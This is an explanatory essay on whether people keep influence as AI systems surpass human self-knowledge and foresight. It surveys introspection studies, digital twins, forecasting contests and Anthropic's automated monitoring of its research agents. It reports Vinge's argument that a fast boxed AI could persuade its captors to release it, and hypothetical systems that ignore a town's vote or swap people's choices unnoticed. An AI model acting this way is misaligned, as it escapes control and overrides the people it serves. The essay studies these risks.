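# Can humanity stay central, or at least take part, as AI outpaces human self-knowledge, foresight and adaptation?

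## What would it mean for humanity to stay central, or only to take part?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which once required human thought, such as translating a text, writing software or planning a series of actions. People still make most of the decisions that steer states, markets and the sciences. Some researchers expect that to change, because AI systems may come to predict people better than people predict themselves, see further ahead than people can, and change faster than human minds and institutions. Would humanity then still direct its own future, share in directing it, or only live off the results? Writers on technology have argued over versions of this question since at least 1960, often misunderstanding each other because they use the same words for different losses.

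Humanity is central if human decisions settle the main direction of civilisation. It is a participant if human choices still change some important outcomes while other agents decide more. It is a beneficiary if people may live well but their choices change no important outcomes. The three positions differ in influence, meaning how much people's choices affect outcomes, whatever their legal rights or standard of living. People have influence over an outcome if it would have changed had they chosen otherwise. Disempowerment is the loss of influence. It is relative if people remain well off, and absolute if they cannot secure basic needs such as food and shelter.

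### One town in three positions

A town could hand its budget to AI systems. One system would write the draft, others would argue over it on behalf of schools, road users and pensioners, and still others would pay the contractors and inspect their work. Residents would vote once a year and otherwise leave the budget to the systems.

Suppose AI systems write a town's budget, and the residents have decided to keep the town small and its farmland open. If the residents later vote for growth and the next budget pays for sewers and housing, they are central, even though none of them could write the budget. If the systems instead choose between growth and farmland based on their own forecasts, and set taxes and borrowing to match, while the residents vote only on whether to keep the hospital, the residents are participants. They still decide something important, but not the town's direction. If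 the residents vote on the budget but the systems respond to a rejection by rewording it and resubmitting the same figures, the residents are only beneficiaries. They have clean streets and a clinic with no waiting list, but their vote doesn't change the budget. The services, the town charter and the turnout could look the same in all three cases, because the difference shows only when the residents want something the systems do not recommend.

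Nominal participation falls in between: people hold the formal right to decide but lack the time, information or skill to use it. Suppose the residents can stop the budget by rejecting it, but the draft is four thousand pages long and reaches them two days before the vote, and nobody in the town has read a public account for twenty years. They approve it every time. By the test above, taken literally, they have plenty of influence, since a "no" would halt everything. Yet they cannot tell a budget that serves them from one that does not, so their wishes don't shape the result.

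None of these positions depends directly on whether people can match AI systems in ability. A patient who cannot perform an operation can still decide whether to have it. But the patient relies on the surgeon to tell the truth and to stop when told to. Whether people could rely on a far more able AI system to do the same is a separate question from whether they could match its ability.

Formal authority is also an unreliable sign that humanity is central or even taking part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people and institutions might hand decisions to automated systems for reasons that look sound in each case, until "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". In this scenario, people might stay numerous and prosperous throughout, so living well is not a reliable sign either.

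It also doesn't help much to ask whether machines still need people. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, noticed that in some large computer-centred control systems of his day, the remaining operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". Such operators may be indispensable and still have no say in what the system is for. Pensioners, by contrast, vote even though no employer needs their work. Still, being needed may protect people's influence over the long run. Gradual disempowerment, the argument that people lose their say as economies and states stop depending on them, relies on this link.

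### Low influence and lost influence

A society with little influence today may or may not be able to win it back. Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two matters apart with a pair of quantities. The first, $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for effective human influence at time $t$, with 0 for none at all. The other is a probability:

$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F)$$

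Here $F$ is a specified hazardous process involving AI, $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful influence, and the superscript $c$ means this loss does not happen. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is therefore the chance that people keep or regain their influence, given that the process is under way.

One can be high while the other is low or falling. A town that has left its budget wholly to machines for five years, but still trains two accountants, holds its own records and can cancel the contract at a month's notice, has a low $H$ and a high $Q$. Another town may decide a good deal this year while it loses its staff, its records and its legal power to change supplier, so its $H$ is respectable but its $Q$ is falling. Neither figure proves that a loss has become permanent. For that, Sienicki and Sienicki require an account of why people could no longer restore their position, and evidence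 that they have delegated a lot is not enough.

The scheme is a set of distinctions. It includes no measurements and no calibrated scale for $H$, and it leaves open how influence is spread among people. The second gap is a serious problem for any claim about "humanity". If ten directors of one company steered the world through their machines, human decisions would settle the direction of civilisation, but almost everyone would have no part in those decisions.

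Arguments that people will lose ground to AI often involve three abilities. The first is forming a self-model, an agent's representation of its own states, dispositions and likely behaviour. If a machine's model of a person is better than that person's self-model, whoever runs the machine may be able to steer choices the person believes are free. The second is foresight, the ability to predict events, plan over long spans and give weight to distant outcomes. An agent that sees further ahead can settle a matter before anyone else knows there is a decision to make. The third is adaptation speed, how quickly an agent or institution changes its behaviour or design when circumstances change. A law that takes three years to pass may regulate systems that nobody uses any more.

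### Where the question came from

Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted computers that could work on a problem with a person instead of returning a printout the following week. In 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He was the only subject and acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. From the log he drew a division of labour in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the machine does the routine work between decisions.

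People are central in that arrangement, but Licklider did not expect it to last forever. Men would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". In between, he expected a "fairly long interim" of joint work. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He cared mostly about the interim and wrote that he made the concession to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, so it should not be read as a worked-out forecast.

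The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument that Licklider had skipped. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good welcomed the prospect, and even held that human survival depended on building the machine early. But he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In this picture, people stay in charge through the machine's cooperation and have no independent means of control.

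Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought the condition hopeless. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that a machine of Good's kind would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that people could not safely lock up such a machine and examine its output, using a thought experiment about speed alone. A prisoner is held in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of theirs. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. The argument assumes that the captors keep listening and that the prisoner wants to get out, and Vinge gave little support for either assumption.

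He also described an alternative to building artificial minds, which he called Intelligence Amplification. It covered ways of raising human ability, including mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, portable network access, and direct links between brain and machine, the forerunners of today's brain-computer interfaces. He thought this approach was probably much easier than pure AI, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings, and he valued it because it "allows our participation". He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the essay he claimed only that it might give people more options, and he reported a reviewer's objection that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite".

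Even the best case in Vinge's essay, which describes what he would ask for if he could have anything, divides humanity. Some people become their own successors. Those who stay as they are can hope for kindness, and perhaps for the appearance of commanding "godlike slaves". They would benefit, but any power they had would be only ceremonial.

Predicted dates have been the weak part of this literature. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

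### Why it presses now

Good's argument begins with machines that design machines, and AI companies have started to publish figures on that. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released what it calls the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no human does. At AL4, the level at which AI "leads", the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none of it at AL5. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March.)

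A high score on this scale is compatible with every position in the town, because the index tracks who carries out the work, and a person who writes the high-level prompt may still be choosing its direction. The monitoring figures are more relevant to influence. About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor screened each action before it took effect. Another automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and Mint reports that about 50 of those reached a human. That may be a sensible use of scarce attention, but it also means that human supervision of all this activity depends on machines selecting the right 50 transcripts.

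Anthropic reported these figures about itself. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, judged that the survey of model use in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic built the new index from work records, so the criticism does not apply to it directly, but outsiders still cannot easily check the index. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says more generally that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

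Public tests show the same trend as the index, though they cover less. CORE-Bench gives a system the code and data from a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Being able to reproduce a study is necessary for doing research, but it is well short of being able to choose what to study.

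The people in charge disagree about whether to use their influence. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged slower AI development, and President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax".

### What one group of experts expects

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, in North Carolina, surveyed technologists, academics, policy people and others about human agency over the winter of 2025–26. It sent more than 4,000 invitations and received 386 responses. The sample was not random, recipients could pass the link on, and the center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* calls the survey non-scientific. The percentages describe only the people who answered, many of whom presumably did so because the subject worried or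 excited them.

Of these, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and 56 per cent expected it by then to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all of people's activities and decisions. The second figure is hard to interpret because the question combined influence with control. A weather forecast influences a farmer's decision but takes nothing away from the farmer, whereas control would. Respondents also disagreed about whether people would be satisfied with AI's role in their lives: 31 per cent expected most people to be more satisfied than not, 32 per cent expected the reverse, and 33 per cent expected an even balance.

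Loss of human agency was the greatest worry in the essays that accompanied the answers, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary, and many contributors thought that most people would accept AI's influence passively and feel no need to resist. Alf Rehn, who teaches innovation and management at the University of Southern Denmark, describes how that might happen in an ordinary office in the Center's *Cultivating Human Agency*. People let AI write the email, then the report, then the performance review and then the reasons for the decision, until their job consists of clicking "approve" on systems they no longer understand, while everyone applauds the productivity.

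## Do machines know people, and themselves, better than people know themselves?

The claim that AI will outdo human self-knowledge combines two claims. The first is that an AI system might predict what a person will choose or feel better than that person can. The second is that a system might have a more accurate picture of its own workings than any human has of theirs. A system could succeed at either task and fail at the other. Testing either claim requires a measure of how well people know themselves, which psychologists have argued about for fifty years.

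### How well do people know themselves?

In the 1970s, experimenters posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used results like this to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They thought people explain their choices by applying general theories of what usually causes such choices, and are right when the theory happens to fit.

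They also relied on an experiment from 1931, in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to weight a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped. Some had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead.

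Nisbett and Wilson were no better at guessing causes than the people they studied. Most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect. They found the position effect by counting many shoppers' choices, which no shopper can do by looking inward. A company with millions of customer records can easily count choices this way.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested how individuals explain their own choices. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26 per cent even when every suspicion they voiced later was counted. They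 explained choices they had never made with as much detail and confidence as their real ones, and some cited features that only the swapped face had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

People do much better when the task is an everyday one and they know to watch themselves. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic, and then stated how much weight they had given to each. The researchers compared these stated weights with weights estimated from the choices by statistical models. The average correlation per person, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 in one version and 0.86 in another. Decision scientists who read a description of the task had predicted 0.44. About half the participants used a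 single attribute and only had to name it, but the averages among the rest were still 0.75 and 0.82. For choices between films, the average correlation was 0.57. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, with between 35 and 47 per cent getting their method fully right.

Nisbett and Wilson could accept most of this, since they expected people to report accurately when the real cause is obvious and plausible, such as the size of a home but not the position of a stocking. But they held that such reports don't come from introspection, and Morris and colleagues have evidence against that. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and who earned a bonus for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the person did. Yet the study also shows how simple a rival to human self-knowledge can be, because it scored people's introspection against a statistical model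 fitted to 100 choices.

The best judge of personality depends on the trait. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) compared the self-ratings of 165 people with ratings by friends and strangers. Vazire proposed that people judge themselves best on traits that others cannot easily see, such as anxiety, while others do better on traits that people badly want or don't want to have, such as intelligence. In *Knowing Others and Being Known*, she reports that self-ratings on such traits were almost unrelated to reality. Friends and family rated everyone generously but still ranked the cleverer people higher. The pattern is less clear for specific abilities. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) found that teenagers and their peers could both judge numerical intelligence validly.

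A machine that estimates people's intelligence better than they do is therefore doing only what a good friend can. Judging how anxious people feel better than they do would be more impressive, but also harder to establish, because their own reports are a large part of the evidence.

### How well do machines predict individuals?

Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell made the best-known early claim in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). A program used the Facebook pages that 86,220 volunteers had "liked" to predict their scores on a personality questionnaire. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.56, against 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. But the scores came from the volunteers' own answers, so this comparison can't show that the program knew people better than they knew themselves. The paper's more relevant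 finding is that the program's personality scores predicted some outcomes outside the questionnaire better than the self-ratings did.

Later researchers used interviews instead of likes. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript, instructed it to imitate that person, and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American opinion survey. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

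The project's first version reported 85 per cent accuracy on the survey, a figure that is easy to misread. It is a normalised score, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of a person's answers that the model matches}}{\text{share of their own answers that the person repeats}}$$

If people repeat their earlier answers 80 per cent of the time and the model matches 68 per cent of their answers, its score is 68/80, or 85 per cent. The model would then be wrong on 32 questions in every 100, while using each person's earlier answers as the prediction would be wrong on 20.

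The raw figures are from the paper's latest revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below shows each figure divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Way of predicting survey answers | Raw accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
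| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers as well | 75.2% | 95% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Normalising makes every method look good. Even giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of any individual, gets a normalised score of 75 per cent. From that baseline, the interview and survey answers together moved the model 13.5 of the 20.2 points towards people's own consistency, or about two thirds of the way. That is a large achievement for two hours of interviewing and some questionnaires.

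Still, a model could score above 79.5 per cent. Suppose someone choosing between A and B picks A nine times in ten, varying at random. Their answers on two occasions agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, but a model that always predicts A is right 90 per cent of the time. A model could therefore beat people's consistency without learning anything they couldn't have told it, since this person could say "I usually answer A". The retest measures how consistent people are without testing how well anyone can predict their answers.

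The simulations also owe much of their success to human self-knowledge. The researchers estimate that participants' interviews contain the answers to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring about four in ten more. But the two-hour interviews apparently did little to help predict choices in economic games played for real money, such as whether to share winnings with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample average for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

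Companies sell simulations of this kind as "digital twins". *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave them a harder test, with 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' accuracy, measured by how close each answer came to the person's on the response scale, was 0.748. A model that knew only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. Twins did better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between twin and human answers was only 0.20, about the same as between height and intelligence.

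The two projects conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar situations, while the survey questions in the other study covered politics, religion and family, which people discuss when they talk about their lives. The projects also used different language models. When Park and colleagues reran one of the tests, their best-informed simulations agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time, so the simulations had captured something individual. But *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a twin can pass at one level of comparison, such as a population's average, and fail at another, such as the individual.

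Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) trained it on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted the choices of participants left out of the training better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. Critics accept that it predicts well but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition and notes that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching human outputs doesn't show whether a system thinks.

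These are serious objections to Centaur as psychology, but they matter less for human influence, because an advertiser who can predict a purchase doesn't need a correct theory of the buyer's mind. A bigger gap is that Centaur was compared with psychologists' models but never with the participants' own forecasts. A fair test would have a person and a machine forecast the same future behaviour, then measure that behaviour independently of both. Vazire and Mehl ran such a test in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, but between people and those who know them, judging both against daily behaviour. Apart from the outcome comparisons in the Facebook study, none of the research on machines described here comes close to such a test, so the claim that machines already know people better than people know themselves remains unproven.

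### What can a language model report about itself?

A language model's explanation of how it did a calculation may be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how one Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked for its method, the model described carrying the one, as schoolbooks do. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text, so its answer resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who also gave standard reasons for their choices.

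Lindsey then looked for cases where a model's report depends on what is happening inside it, using a method that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls concept injection. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. They add that pattern during an unrelated conversation and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Like the experimenters who swapped the photographs, they know the right answer because they made the change themselves. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the concept. It did so before the concept had affected its text, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

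But it usually failed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, with almost no false alarms. Even the successful reports may be partly invented. The model described one injected thought as "overly intense", which the original researchers suspect was an embellishment prompted by the question. Comparing the 20 per cent with the 13 per cent of face swaps that people caught at once would not mean much, because the tasks have too little in common.

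Other researchers have reproduced the effect in openly available models, and some have looked for less impressive explanations, such as the model detecting only that the text seems unlikely given its altered state. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald reported a clearer negative result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested whether a model's answers about grammar and word prediction matched its own internal probabilities more closely than those of a similar model. They found no evidence of this privileged access, the kind of advantage that people had over observers in the choices between homes.

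*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) offers an account of which internal states a model can report. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that measures how a piece of internal activity affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The tool is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a small set of representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic and inaccessible.

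The name comes from a theory of human consciousness, and two of the theory's originators, Dehaene and Naccache, responded to the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say the paper was still changing, partly in answer to their queries, so their commentary is closer to a review than to an independent replication. This section doesn't need to settle whether Claude is conscious, because a conscious report can be as mistaken as any other. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, language models, like humans, can report only a fraction of what goes on inside them.

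### Copying, inspecting and editing

The stronger case for machine self-knowledge relies on copying rather than introspection. A language model is a set of files, so a developer can run a copy on tomorrow's question and read the answer today, which no one can do with a person. If the input and the random choices are the same, the copy will behave like the original, apart from small differences caused by hardware.

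Developers can also look inside a model. The Jacobian lens shows which concepts are active without relying on the model's own reports, which can be wrong. Developers can also change the model so that it reports more accurately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa (2026), who used light extra training to make models detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections, and name 71.2 per cent of concepts that had played no part in the training, with no false alarms. Training a model to recognise one kind of interference doesn't give it general self-knowledge, but people have no comparable procedure, so a shopper who learns that she favours the stockings on the right can only try to remember it next time.

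For now, these advantages belong mostly to whoever holds the files. A chatbot can't access its own files unless someone lets it, and most of its users can't access them either. AI systems could gain more access as companies let them do more of the research on their successors, because copying, inspecting and editing models is a large part of that work.

### Telling people what they will do

Even a perfect model of a person may be unable to tell that person a correct prediction, because hearing it can change what the person does. Suppose a machine tells Anna whether she will order tea or coffee, and Anna, who enjoys proving forecasters wrong, orders the other drink. Write the prediction as $P$, with 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and her response as $f(P) = 1 - P$. The prediction is correct only if $P = f(P)$, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so more data would not help. The machine could still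 predict her order correctly if it kept the prediction from her.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, applied similar reasoning to machines in 1950. To predict its own future completely, a machine must predict the moment when it finishes the prediction, and it cannot have full information about that moment beforehand. In *Physical limits of inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result. He showed that, whatever the laws of physics, any device that predicts, observes or remembers has some question it cannot answer correctly. A simple example is "Will your answer to this question be no?", to which both "yes" and "no" are wrong. A model cannot escape the limit by running a copy of itself to learn what it will do, because once it has read the result, it has information that the copy lacked.

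Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) that before a person makes a choice, there is no complete prediction of it that she would be wrong to reject. Suppose Anna's brain is a perfectly regular mechanism, and an observer has a full description of what it will do next. If Anna believed the description, her brain would change, and the description might no longer be true. The observer could write a version that allows for her belief, but it would be accurate only if she believed it, so she would not be wrong to reject it. The observer could still privately hold a true prediction.

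Despite these limits, much behaviour can still be predicted. Most people who are told that they will brush their teeth tonight will still brush them. Forecasts about crowds can also stay accurate after publication, as the economist Herbert Simon argued about elections in 1954. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if no poll appeared, and loses a fifth of a point for every point by which a published poll puts her above 50. Publishing a forecast of 60 would reduce her vote to 58, but a forecast of 58.3 would be right. More generally, if the result $f(p)$ changes smoothly with the published forecast $p$, and both lie between 0 and 1, some forecast will match the result it produces, so that $p = f(p)$.

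The same knowledge of how people react can be used to steer them. Someone who knows Anna's habit of defying predictions and wants her to drink coffee need only tell her that she will order tea. Hearing a prediction therefore lets her defy it, but protects her from being steered only if she can also find out who made it and why.

### Prediction and authority

If a machine correctly forecasts a town's budget vote every year and the vote still settles the budget, the residents have lost no influence, because a different vote would have produced a different budget and a wrong forecast. They lose influence when someone skips the vote and uses the forecast instead. At present that would also be inaccurate, since even the best simulation given interviews and survey answers got more than a quarter of the survey questions wrong. But even if the forecast were perfect, replacing the vote with it would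 take something from the residents, who could no longer surprise anyone by changing their minds.

A serious argument on the other side starts from John Stuart Mill's defence of individual liberty, which rests partly on the claim that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. If a machine came to know them better, this part of his defence would weaken, and on matters where friends already judge better, people would be wise to listen to outsiders. But giving someone good advice doesn't confer a right to decide for them. A prediction of what someone will do also doesn't show what is good for them, or even what they want. For example, predicting that a smoker will smoke tonight is no reason to give him a cigarette. It can be reasonable to use a prediction in place of a choice when the person cannot make one, as when a patient is unconscious. People who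 ask chatbots to make value judgements for them are a less clear case, because they are able to choose but prefer not to.

Even weak predictions can give the predictor leverage. Suppose a campaign wants to find people who are likely to share a misleading story, and its predictions have the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found. It contacts the tenth of the population with the highest predicted scores. If both predicted and actual scores follow a bell curve, the group's predicted scores will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the population mean, and its actual scores about $0.20 \times 1.75 = 0.35$. The campaign would know very little about any one of these people, but it would get more shares for its money than by contacting people at random.

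A seller could also try a thousand pitches on a customer's twin and send the customer only the one that worked best. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes an early step in this direction, in which researchers built twins of 301 young adult smokers to predict how effective each smoker would find particular messages. The twins captured some differences between individuals. A health service or a cigarette company would most want to know whether choosing messages this way changes what people do, which the researchers had not yet tested.

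Choice blindness poses a cruder danger, because a system needs no model of the person to exploit it. If people often fail to notice that they have received the option they rejected, a system acting on their behalf could replace their choices with its own, and they might even defend the result. Better introspection would be a poor safeguard. A record of the original choice would work better, as Johansson's participants would have caught far more of the swaps if they had marked the photograph they chose.

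## Do machines see further ahead than people do?

To predict which story a voter will share next week, a campaign needs a good model of the voter but hardly any foresight. An agent can also have one part of foresight, whether accurate prediction, long-range planning or concern for the distant future, without the others. A weather service makes accurate forecasts without planning anything. A chess program plans many moves ahead but has no concern for what happens after the game. Someone who plants oaks for her great-grandchildren cares about the distant future, but she may be bad at predicting the next election.

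### How good are machine forecasts?

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast of an event that happens scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance expects to score $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$ if she says so, and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90 per cent.

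ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model in an early round scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. Those scores are roughly equivalent to missing every question by 32 and 28 percentage points, respectively. In a later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute extrapolated that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026.

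By July, some AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning a gap at least as large would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time if the two were equally accurate. For the others it was between 0.14 and 0.16. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the two groups answered different questions, and it has to adjust for this statistically.

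ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. A computer generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics, where looking up past rates helps a lot. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events that require more judgement. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In April, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) still reported a clear human lead on market questions, 0.039 against 0.059 (lower is better). It was published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. By July, Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

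But entrants can see the market price when they answer a market question. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have done about as well as the leaders. On these questions, a good score partly reflects the foresight of the traders who set the price.

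A second comparison comes from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on a website for forecasting public events. An AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants had answered questions on subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that building it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, likens such results to exhibition matches.

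Metaculus also runs a stricter contest between paid professionals and bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027, so the bots may be ahead of schedule.

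Machines have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Their advantage in speed and price is much larger. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters takes a week and costs more than $10,000, whereas one from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A government with such a system could ask a thousand questions about a policy instead of one, which would help it notice problems early even if no single answer were better than a superforecaster's.

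The most useful forecasts for choosing a policy are conditional. Residents deciding whether to let their town grow want to know what will happen to taxes if they build the sewers and if they don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought machines were improving but still trailed superforecasters.

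Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Towns that build sewers may already be growing, so higher tax revenue after construction does not show that the sewers caused the increase. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI systems can separate cause from coincidence. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, which they cannot do with a real town.

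### What about forecasts beyond a few years?

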